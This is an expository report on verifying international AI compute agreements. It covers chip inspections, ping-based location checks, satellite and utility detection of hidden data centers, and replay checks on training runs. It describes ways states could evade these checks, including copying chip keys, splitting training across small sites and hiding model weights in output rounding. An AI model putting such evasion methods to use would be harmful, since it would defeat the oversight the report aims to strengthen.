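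Random dates matter as much as short notice. Suppose an owner removes 1% of a site's chips for three months, and each visit in that period has a 95% chance of finding that chips are missing. Four visits on random dates during the year would have about a 66% chance of catching the owner, and twelve would have about a 96% chance. Four visits on dates announced long in advance might miss the removal entirely.

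Twelve visits like the one above would take 240 person-days a year. INFCIRC/153 allows at most 50 for routine inspections of a reactor or a sealed store. A data center agreement would therefore need a much higher limit, smaller samples, or cameras that both sides trusted enough to replace most of the visits.

### What inspectors may not see

Under the Additional Protocol, a state can ask for "managed access" to protect commercial secrets or information that would help others build weapons. Managed access must still let inspectors establish that the site has no undeclared material or activities. Inspectors at uranium enrichment plants work under similar restrictions. They can enter the centrifuge halls at short notice to look around, measure radiation, take samples and check seals, but the procedures protect details of the enrichment technology.

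A data center's secrets include model weights, training data, code, customers' names and perhaps the way its chips are connected. Inspectors don't need any of these to count chips, so the owner could turn off screens, cover network equipment and keep the inspectors' phones outside.

The device that reads the chips is harder to agree on. The owner will worry that an inspector's device could steal data or leave something behind, and the inspectors will worry that the owner's device could give false answers. The IAEA shares equipment with states and operators under arrangements meant to keep its conclusions independent. For chips, the inspectors could bring a batch of identical readers, use one the owner picks at random, and let the owner take the others apart.

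Managed access can hide what a military cluster does, but inspectors who count its chips still learn how large it is. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even a site's location or computing capacity could reveal strategically sensitive facts.

Wasil and colleagues would also have inspectors examine chips' activity logs and records of large training runs. They suggest giving inspectors enough access to rule out an unauthorized run without showing them exactly what the chips are doing. Limiting access in this way is much harder than hiding a screen during a chip count.

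### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Many experts have dismissed the idea of an "IAEA for AI". Krawec observes that they often object to the organization as a whole, citing differences in technology, enforcement and the role of states. She thinks it is more useful to judge each of the agency's tools separately. Judged that way, the tools for counting things carry over to AI much better than the tools for finding out how those things have been used.

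Like chips, uranium has civilian uses, but a state has to enrich it much further to make a bomb, and inspectors can measure enrichment. A chip that has just been used for a forbidden training run looks the same as one that has been ranking advertisements. Sealing a drum of uranium also prevents anyone from using it, while a chip in a sealed rack can keep computing. An inventory therefore limits what a state can do with hidden chips, but gives inspectors little information about how it uses the declared ones. Counting is still worthwhile, because checks on the use of declared chips are much less valuable if an unknown number of others exist. Most civilian owners needn't be involved. Baker and colleagues, for instance, consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

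Model weights are a more serious problem for the comparison. If 8 kilograms of plutonium go missing, somebody's accounts will show a shortfall, but a model can be copied without creating one. Returning the chips after a secret training run also doesn't undo the training. Nuclear safeguards aim to give warning before a state finishes its weapon, and data center inspections could similarly give warning before a training run finishes. That wouldn't help with models that a state stole or trained before the agreement.

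International safeguards can cover privately owned facilities. Companies run many nuclear plants, and the IAEA deals with them through their governments, which must keep national accounts of nuclear material. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects plants that make toxic chemicals or their ingredients. According to Wasil and colleagues, its inspectors take an initial tour, draw up a plan, examine the plant and review its records. How intensively they inspect depends on which of three risk categories the chemicals belong to. A similar system for data centers could require frequent visits to the largest clusters and occasional visits to sites with a few thousand chips.

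A harder problem is that the compute needed for a given AI capability falls every year, while the plutonium needed for a bomb does not. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, as assumed earlier, a significant quantity of 8,000 H100e would have to shrink to about 2,700 after one year and 900 after two to guard against the same capability. By then, the number of random checks for the state with 2 million chips would have risen from 750 to about 6,700. An agreement could schedule these reductions in advance, but each one would raise the cost of inspection. At some point the parties would have to stop trying to keep that capability out of reach and concentrate on the frontier.

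The nuclear system also treats states unequally. The five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) offer the IAEA a list of eligible facilities, and the agency chooses which ones to inspect. For 2024 the agency concluded only that material at the selected facilities had stayed in peaceful use or that the states had withdrawn it as their agreements allow (Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*). Two of the five, the United States and China, together have 82% of the world's AI compute. Neither has ever accepted IAEA inspections as comprehensive as those an AI agreement would ask of them, and states with little compute could reasonably refuse stricter checks than those two accept.

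Arms control between nuclear powers is a better precedent for that relationship. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, gave each side up to 18 inspections a year to check, for example, the number of warheads on a deployed missile. Both sides had the same rights, and neither had to rely on an international agency.

If a state declared 100 large data centers and was cheating at ten of them, 18 random visits would have an 88% chance of reaching at least one of the ten. If it was cheating at only one, the chance would be 18%. START I, an earlier treaty, also let inspectors monitor certain facilities continuously, which might suit a site as large as New Carlisle. But inspections between equals depend on the relationship between them. New START's inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty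 expired in February 2026.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also allows challenge inspections, which a member can request at short notice when it suspects another of breaking the rules. For data centers, this would let a state follow up on intelligence about a particular building. A government might still turn the inspectors away, but Baker and colleagues point out that other states could take a refusal as a sign of a violation, as they do in the nuclear system. However, requesting a challenge inspection amounts to a public accusation, and no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Random visits are easier to use because selecting a site doesn't imply suspicion.

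## Checking a chip's location after it is sold

An inspection shows where a chip is on the day of the visit. To find out whether it stays there, a verifier can regularly send the chip messages over the internet and time the replies. Researchers call this ping-based or delay-based location verification. Most of the work on it so far aims to catch smugglers of American chips, which is easier than checking a rival's whole inventory.

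### How the timing works

The verifier runs "landmark" servers in known places. One of them sends the chip a random number, as an inspector's device would on a visit. The chip signs the number with its secret key, and the server checks the signature and records how long the exchange took. Nobody can prepare the signature in advance, because the number is new each time.

Signals cover about 200 km of optical fiber per millisecond (ms), and they have to go there and back, so:

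maximum distance = 200 km/ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 ms puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. The chip is usually much closer, because cable detours, routers, congestion and the signing itself all add time. Every millisecond of delay adds 100 km to the limit. If a chip is 50 km away and the delays come to 3 ms, the round trip takes 3.5 ms, which shows only that the chip is within 350 km. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, since delay can only make a chip look farther away.

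For the same reason, a ping can show that a chip is near a server but not that it is far from one, so an owner can show that a chip isn't in China only by showing that it is near a server somewhere else. Kuala Lumpur is nearly 1,900 km from the closest part of Hainan, China's southern island province, so a chip that answers a server there within 18 ms can't be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within about 1.3 ms to rule out China. A server in Singapore couldn't rule out China for a chip in Hanoi, because Hanoi is farther from Singapore than Hainan is.

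### Fast links, missing servers and stolen keys

A verifier can get a tighter estimate by subtracting the delay that is normal on the public internet. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that an owner with a private fiber line avoids much of that delay, so a distant chip may seem close. The limit in the formula still holds for private fiber, but not for a radio link, because radio waves travel through air at almost 300 km per millisecond. At that speed, the 10 ms reply allows for a distance of 1,500 km.

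The servers must be close to the data centers they check. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, IAPS estimates that the system would need 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Existing cloud servers might work instead of new ones. A demonstration with Nvidia's H100 used servers that Google rents out.

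The ping check depends on the chip's key staying secret. If somebody copies the key out of the chip, another device near the server can answer in the chip's place, and the ping then measures the distance to that device. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead of by a key. The prototype re-identified up to 100% of chips in small tests. Large sites would need a very low error rate, since even 0.1% would produce 100 false alarms each time a verifier checked 100,000 chips.

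A chip also can't respond to a ping if it is switched off, disconnected or still in its box. The 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong in November 2026, for example, could not have responded. A missing response is therefore a reason to investigate, and the verifier needs a registry to know which chips should be responding. IAPS lists other warning signs, such as a sudden change in response time or a reported position in the middle of an ocean.

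### Comparing the methods

In October 2026 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Tracking AI Chips*, a study of location checks for enforcing American export controls. Jacob Feldgoise, who wrote it with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, described the results in an interview with Tavenner. The study compares five families of methods:

- physical inspections
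- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which includes satellite positioning (GPS), estimates based on nearby networks, and pings

IAPS judges each method of locating a chip by whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings meet all four criteria. The other methods all fall short on security, and some also fall short on accuracy or verifiability. For example, IAPS found that GPS can locate a device to within about 3 meters, compared with 10 to 1,000 km for pings, but that equipment costing about $200 can fake a GPS position. GPS signals are also too weak to pass through data center walls.

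The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating for each one what inspections and pings would cost and how many diverted chips they would find. Pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario, probably because inspectors have to travel to every site, while each additional chip adds little to the cost of pings. If IAPS's network of servers covered a million chips, it would cost between $2.50 and $12.50 per chip each year, and covering a second million might add very little to the total.

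This result is about smugglers. A government that could copy keys out of thousands of chips might defeat the pings completely, leaving only inspectors with a chance of finding missing chips. But BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* points out that an owner can fool inspectors by showing them replica servers that don't work. Asking each sampled chip for a signature would expose the replicas.

Feldgoise says pings have serious limitations and recommends supplementing them with physical inspections, especially to follow up leads. CSET puts the accuracy of pings at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too coarse to reliably tell neighboring data centers apart. Pings also can't show who is using a chip. CSET doesn't expect any method to stop smuggling altogether. Location checks would give investigators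 leads and make smuggling more expensive, but Feldgoise thinks nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make exporters use some form of location check. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and members of both parties sponsored a matching bill in the House. As of December 4, 2026, it was not yet law. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July on a move to add it and two other chip measures to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His approval was the last they needed to go into the defense bill,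 according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, but congressional leaders had not yet released the final text.

The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 may differ from the final one. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the March version's main provisions and compares its deadlines with those of the original bill. The last column assumes that the March version becomes law in December 2026.

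| Duty | Original bill, May 2025 | Committee text, March 2026 | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exported chips need a security mechanism | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Exporters must report failed checks and tampering | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Commerce Department assesses stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Commerce requires the stronger mechanisms | Mandatory | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment | December 2030 |

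The committee text leaves the choice of mechanism to the Commerce Department. Pings or "periodic" audits at the buyer's site would both qualify. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the text doesn't require those audits to be random or at short notice. The requirement applies when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so it appears not to cover chips that are already abroad and don't change hands. Another clause allows but doesn't require the department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and end user. Rehman would make that record compulsory, partly because it could help verify a later treaty.

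Supporters and critics disagree about whether the bill would lead to remote control of chips. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill, says the bill forbids kill switches, which disable a chip remotely. But the passage it quotes says only that the bill doesn't require mechanisms that could hinder how a chip works.

### Is it feasible?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that of course the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in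 writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm it.

Other evidence supports Foster. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's own documentation, its processors already contain the key that pings require. IAPS thought a rollout might take as little as six months. But the industry had objections beyond the technical ones. In an earlier letter to Congress, the association and other trade groups argued that tracking could cost too much and still fail to achieve its goals.

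Nvidia itself weakened the claim that checking a chip's location is infeasible when it announced on November 30, 2026 that "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Customers can use the software to prove their chips' identity and location when the US export agency audits them. It judges location from communication delays and from data that the servers report about themselves, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

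Fleet Intelligence covers a little over 100,000 chips so far, less than 2% of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026 alone. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement will start or what happens to a company that refuses. The software relies on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. That leaves out the H100 and H200, although the earlier demonstration suggests that H100s could take part in a ping-based system. The new rule also does not apply to the American hyperscalers, which own most of the world's AI compute.

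Hoefer's *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025) argues that owners can easily route pings through other networks, and that honest companies would bear most of the burden. The first objection is the weaker one, because a detour adds delay and makes the chip look farther away. The second is stronger, since a smuggler can leave a chip offline while law-abiding owners have to explain every outage. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* is more optimistic, arguing that location checks would still help a small enforcement agency decide where to look first.

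### When several states rely on the check

For export controls, it's enough to show that a chip is outside a restricted country, and servers in friendly countries can do that. Two rivals checking each other's inventories have to confirm that each chip is at its declared site. IAPS treats this as a separate problem with several unresolved issues.

One open question is where to put the servers that ping the chips and who should run them. Suppose China declares a data center in Beijing and the nearest American server is in Seoul, about 950 km away. Even the fastest possible reply would leave all of South Korea and parts of Japan and northeastern China as possible locations. Each country would therefore want servers in the other. The host could move a server or interfere with its clock, so the visiting side would need to seal and inspect its own equipment. The host could also slow down the traffic,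 but this would only make its own chips look misplaced. If both governments pinged the same chips from their own servers, neither would have to accept the other's measurements.

The keys are a harder problem because, in today's system, the server trusts a chip's key on the designer's word. If Huawei kept copies of its chips' keys, or vouched for chips that didn't exist, it could answer pings on behalf of hardware that was somewhere else. China would have the same worry about Nvidia. Inspectors could reduce the risk by recording the public half of each chip's key when they first see the chip, so that later pings could be matched to hardware they had examined. They might also record a hardware fingerprint, if Tee and Happel's method works at scale. An owner could still copy the secret keys after the inspectors left.

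Pings would be most useful between inspections. In the earlier example, an owner who removed 1% of a site's 100,000 chips for three months had about a one-in-three chance of escaping detection with four random visits a year. Daily pings would show within a day that 1,000 chips had stopped responding, unless the owner had copied their keys first. Pings might not detect chips moved to another building a few kilometers away.

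How useful it is to know which country a chip is in depends on the commitment being verified. It's nearly enough for an export ban, and it helps with an inventory that counts chips by country. It's almost no help in verifying a limit on training, because the person using the chip can be anywhere. In Hoefer's example, a chip in Singapore might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China, and a ping would give the same result in both cases.

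American regulators have begun to deal with rental separately. Under a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, a data center abroad needs a US license to supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies with headquarters in China (Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). An H100 is rated at about 15,800 points, so the threshold equals about 760 chips, which would take about ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Nvidia now also asks neoclouds for their customers' names and capacity needs before it allocates chips to them. Even after confirming where chips are, two rival states would need similar customer records from each other's cloud companies, and a way to check those records, to know much about who was using the chips.

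## Looking for undeclared data centers

Inspections and location checks cover only chips the verifier already knows about. A state that kept some chips off its registry would still need a building to run them in, so the verifier can also search for buildings. Large sites are much easier to find than small ones.

### Signs of a large site

A site with 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts (MW). Estimates range from 100 to 160 MW, depending on the site's efficiency and how much of the cooling they include. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* compares a site with 5,000 H100s, which draws about 6 MW, to 5,500 American homes, so 100,000 chips would use as much electricity as about 110,000 homes. That much power normally arrives through a substation and high-voltage lines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*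 (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, notes that public satellite images already show the lines to aluminum smelters and desalination plants, which need about as much power. It also says that buried lines are unlikely to supply any large data center today.

Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, which the owner must remove with chillers or cooling towers. Construction is also visible and usually takes long enough to give outsiders a year or more of warning. The owner's purchases leave records with suppliers, banks and customs offices, and the builders and technicians know at least part of what the site is for. Network links are a weaker sign, because the heavy traffic in a training run stays inside the building.

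| Method | What it can show | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, including infrared | Buildings, construction, cooling equipment, waste heat | Nobody's |
| Aircraft and drones | The same features, closer up and from the side | The host's, for airspace access |
| Grid data | Large, steady loads | The host's utilities |
| Supplier, customs and bank records | Purchases of chips and equipment | Suppliers, banks and their governments |
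| Open-source research | Permits, company statements, photographs | Nobody's, but the host decides how much is public |
| Intelligence | Communications, documents, informants' reports | Nobody's |
| Ground sensors | Vibration, noise, electromagnetic emissions | Usually the host's, for access near the site |
| Whistleblowers | What insiders know | No formal consent, but the host can punish them |

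Wasil and colleagues include grid monitoring among the methods that need no consent, because spies could obtain the data. An agreement could also require utilities to share it openly. The draft treaty points out that electricity data is less sensitive than most intelligence, so states could share it with each other more easily.

### What observers have found so far

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested satellite images on two known sites. One was a data center that Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In October 2024 the company said the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but images showed workers still building the roof in November 2025. Data centers typically take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation.

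The other site was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which has 200,000 GPUs. Epoch AI's method of counting visible cooling equipment put its power capacity at 200 to 500 MW, and the published figure is 300 MW. At 1.3 kW per H100, the estimated range would correspond to 150,000 to 380,000 H100s. Aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus in spring 2025, when xAI had been offered permits for 15. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. A site that generates its own power can stay out of a utility's records, but its turbines may be visible in photographs.

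The Federation of American Scientists report concludes that satellite images are better for monitoring known sites than for finding unknown ones, because many data halls look like ordinary large buildings. Searching a whole country is also expensive. Commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometer, so a single set covering China would cost at least $140 million. A government with its own satellites would not have to buy the images, but people or software would still have to examine the same area.

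Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising because computing hardware gives off heat that is hard to mask. However, they don't say how large a site must be to be detected this way, and heat shows only that a building uses a lot of energy.

Public documents are most useful where companies need permits and neighbors complain. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that even in the United States, Epoch AI expects to miss many sites below 100 MW, which could add up to a significant amount of compute. Who rents the chips at a known site is sometimes secret.

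Insiders can reveal what photographs would not show. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties their information leads to. Three people who reported misuse of customer funds at the bank Merrill Lynch shared $83 million. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programs as ready to use, but warn that their effectiveness depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal those people are. A reward is also worth less to someone who can't safely leave the country to collect it.

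### Detection by facility size

In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten examined how well these methods would work for sites of four sizes. The results below assume that nobody is trying to hide the site.

| H100e at the site | Power | Satellite images | With airspace access | With utility records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Work | Works | Work |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly work | Works | Show the load, but many other users look similar |
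| 1,000 | 1 MW | Unreliable | Clears up some doubtful cases | Narrow the search a little |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Don't work | Doesn't work | Don't work |

Larger undeclared data centers are easier to find mainly because of their cooling. A site with 10,000 H100e needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor but often has a row of tall cooling towers beside it. This is unusual for a building of that size, since only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100e can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter container with an ordinary air-conditioning unit.

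Airspace access helps most for data centers of around 1,000 H100e, where a closer view may settle what a satellite image leaves unclear. Utility records show which customers' demand hardly changes between day and night, but cryptocurrency mines, paper mills and chemical plants have similar demand. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. Utility records are therefore most useful for checking buildings that already look suspicious.

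The 10,000 figure rests on a single study, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. The researcher Joshua Clymer built software that classifies buildings in satellite images. It recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that. Recognizing a data center in a picture is easier than searching a country for one, so this result need not contradict the Federation's doubts about finding unknown sites. If the software wrongly flagged 0.1% of a million large buildings, analysts would have 1,000 false leads to check.

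Deliberate concealment makes all these results worse. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100e, but they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. Intelligence agencies may do better than public research suggests. The host state can also refuse overflights and withhold utility records just when another state becomes suspicious, so negotiators would need to write overflight rights and access to those records into the agreement from the start.

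More efficient chips will also change the figures in the table. *Mechanisms to Verify* cites an estimate that computing performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. The amount of cooling equipment a site needs depends on how much power it uses. If the smallest site satellites can reliably find today uses 10 MW and holds 10,000 H100e, a site using the same power two years later might hold about 26,000 H100e.

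### Combining weak evidence

A verifier doesn't have to rely on a single method. If three methods find a hidden site with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

With a 50% chance for each, all three fail only 12.5% of the time, so the combined chance is 87.5%.

Detection methods described as independent can fail for the same reason. Koopmanschap and Barten call satellite images and power records independent, since a building that looks ordinary may still use a suspicious amount of electricity. But a factory with heavy power lines and large cooling equipment would offer an innocent explanation for what both sources show, so the draft treaty suggests that inspectors might have to visit every aluminum smelter. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work as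 largely independent, though a small and loyal staff would make all three less likely to succeed.

Suppose states hide half of all secret sites carefully and half carelessly. Each method finds 80% of the carelessly hidden sites and 20% of the carefully hidden ones, so it still finds 50% overall. Three methods together would find 99% of the carelessly hidden sites but only 49% of the carefully hidden ones, or 74% overall. A government planning a major violation would presumably hide its sites carefully, so 49% is the more relevant figure.

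False alarms also add up. If each method wrongly flags 5% of innocent buildings, a verifier that uses three methods and follows up every flag will investigate 143 of every 1,000 innocent buildings. Waiting until two methods agree cuts that to about 7, but lowers the chance of catching an undeclared data center from 87.5% to 50%. It therefore makes sense to use cheap methods first and request an inspection only after a second source supports the suspicion.

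### How small a site matters

Whether an undeclared data center can be found depends on the training limit in the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals with strict limits on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. At the rate assumed earlier, a single site would need about 79,000 H100s to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, and satellites would have a good chance of finding a site that large. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 7,900, which is close to the point where satellite images become unreliable. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty, would need about 79, and no method in the table could find them.

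These figures assume that the whole run takes place at one site. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes how large companies could instead link several of their own clusters, or many volunteers could pool chips over the internet. Google has already trained its Gemini Ultra model across multiple data centers, using its own fast network.

Training over slower links requires a different method. In ordinary data-parallel training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and exchanges corrections with the other groups after every batch of data. With newer methods, each site trains its copy alone for tens or hundreds of steps, then sends a compressed summary of the changes. In an experiment with eight groups of chips, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) found that training this way across separate locations was about as fast as training in one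 place, while ordinary data-parallel training across separate locations was more than 10 to 20 times slower.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Covenant-72B* what they call the largest training run yet over the public internet. Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens. The run used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of Grok 4's training compute. The chips spent 70 seconds exchanging updates for every 20 minutes of computing, so communication took only about 5.5% of the total time.

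A newer run was smaller, but its hardware was much more ordinary. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, reported in July that 330 computers, most of them with consumer graphics cards, had trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters in 40 days. The system processed 63% as much data as a conventional H100 cluster with the same total computing power. Chip registries that list only data center accelerators would miss most of that hardware.

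Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) finds that the compute used in decentralized training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, but predicts that volunteer networks won't gather frontier amounts of compute this decade. This forecast is less reassuring about a state, which could use chips it already owns instead of recruiting volunteers.

Splitting the training run across sites would make it less efficient for the state. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one group of chips to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. If that trend continued, a run across 20 sites would need about 1.8 times the compute of a centralized run to produce an equally good model.

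| Time available | H100s at a single site, for 10²⁶ FLOP | H100s at each of 20 sites, for an equally good model |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 96,000 | 8,600 |
| 90 days | 32,000 | 2,900 |
| One year | 7,900 | 710 |

Given a year, each of the 20 sites would draw less than 1 MW. Nobody has publicly shown that these methods work over ordinary internet links at 10²⁶ FLOP, about 200 times the size of the Covenant run. The penalty for 20 sites is also an extrapolation. Even so, a verifier enforcing a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP couldn't safely ignore sites with a few thousand chips, or even several hundred if the state was patient.

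Splitting up a run also creates risks for the state. The state needs more buildings and staff, and it can't cut the sites off from outside networks because they have to keep exchanging updates. If the verifier had an independent 10% chance of finding each site, it would have an 88% chance of finding at least one of the 20. If the chance were 1% per site, that would fall to 18%. Finding one site would expose only a twentieth of the chips, but its network connections and purchase records might lead the verifier to the others.

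Decentralized training also weakens the proposal to enforce an inference-only promise by limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips. Participants in the Covenant run compressed their updates more than 146-fold, so a connection too slow for ordinary training might be fast enough for decentralized training. The speed limit would have to be lower, which could interfere with some legitimate inference.

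*Mechanisms to Verify* recommends focusing on chips instead of buildings, partly because a state could probably hide many clusters of 5,000 chips. Accounting for chips also puts an upper limit on the total hardware in hidden sites, however the state divides it among them.

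## Confirming what a foreign cluster trained without seeing the model

A state can declare every chip it owns and still use those chips to break a limit on training. To enforce the limit, the verifier needs to know that each declared training run happened as described and that the cluster didn't also carry out a large undeclared one. Baker and colleagues treat these as separate goals. Repeating part of the declared work can confirm a declaration, but ruling out undeclared work requires a record of everything the cluster did. In both cases, the state will want to keep its weights, training data and code secret.

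### Repeating a sample of the run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed the basic scheme. Software on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, and developers would keep enough records to prove how a training run had produced those snapshots. Governments would also monitor chip sales, so that nobody could build up a large untracked stock. With some later additions, the check works like this:

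1. Before training, the prover makes a cryptographic commitment (a digital fingerprint) of the code, settings, training data and starting weights, and sends the fingerprints to the verifier.
2. During training, the prover saves snapshots at regular intervals and sends a fingerprint of each one. The snapshots divide the run into segments.
3. The verifier picks some segments at random.
4. The prover gives the files for those segments to a facility that both sides trust, which checks them against the fingerprints.
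5. The facility starts from the snapshot at the beginning of each segment, repeats the training, and compares the result with the snapshot at the end.
6. The facility tells both sides only whether the results match.

Any change to a file changes its fingerprint, so the prover can't rewrite the record after learning which segments the verifier has picked.

Suppose a developer divides a run the size of Grok 4's into 10,000 segments. On 100,000 H100s, each segment takes about 21 minutes. The formula that inspectors use to look for missing chips also gives the number of segments to repeat:

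| False segments | Segments to repeat for a 95% chance of finding one | Share of the run's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 300 | 3% |
| 10 | 2,600 | 26% |
| 1 | 9,500 | 95% |

A prover might hide a secret run by claiming that its chips spent the time on the declared run. To hide a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, it would have to falsify about 20% of the segments, and repeating 15 segments would have a 96% chance of exposing it.

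Sampling is much weaker against a single substitution. A prover could secretly train a better model at another site and swap in its weights partway through the declared run. Only the segment with the swap would fail a check, and 300 checks would have a 3% chance of including that segment.

Dividing training into smaller pieces helps with this. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model they aren't allowed to see. It divides training by the model's layers as well as by time, so one block might cover four layers for three training steps. A run with 100 layers and 100,000 steps would then have about 833,000 blocks. If 1% of them were false, repeating 300 would have a 95% chance of detecting it and take only 0.04% of the run's compute. A swap of the whole model would falsify just 25 blocks,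 one for each group of layers. Repeating 25,000 blocks, which would use 3% of the run's compute, would raise the chance of catching the swap to 53%.

This requires the prover to fingerprint and store much more intermediate data. Jin and colleagues reduce the delay by splitting the data into chunks and fingerprinting them in parallel on the AI chips. They tested AFTUNE with several open-source models and report modest overhead. However, the customers in their setting supplied the training data themselves, an advantage a rival state wouldn't have.

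### Small differences in arithmetic

Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 comes to 1.00 if the computer works from left to right, but 1.01 if it adds the two small numbers first. The order in which an AI chip adds depends on the type of chip, its software and how much work it is handling at once. Honestly repeating a training run can therefore produce slightly different weights, and a difference of one bit changes the fingerprint completely.

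One answer is to reproduce the rounding exactly. In the MIRI working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya argues that this is possible if the prover records the chip type, exact weights, software versions, division of work among chips and batch size (how many requests the chips process together). During inference, only the batch size changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has demonstrated exact replay by software emulation for Qwen3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. The replay can run on different chips, but it must add numbers in the original order. For a training run, that would include the order in which 100,000 chips combined their corrections to the weights.

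The other answer is to tolerate small differences. DiFR, a test that Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025, checks whether a particular model could plausibly have produced a given answer. It processes the finished text in one pass, which is much faster than regenerating it word by word. According to Cankaya, DiFR can detect whether an operator has secretly used a lower-precision version of the model. DiFR tests inference, but AFTUNE takes a similar approach to training, comparing recomputed values with recorded ones and allowing for rounding. Short segments make this easier because rounding differences have less time to build up.

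A tolerance also gives the prover some room to hide information. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates that replay tests leave about 0.1 bits of freedom in each token of output. At that rate, 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens a second each could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to move a one-terabyte model off the site in under three days, hidden in ordinary-looking answers. Exact replay would close this gap. The paper cites software that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released with its V4 model as evidence that reproducible arithmetic can work in a large commercial system with little loss of speed.

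### Recording everything that goes in and out

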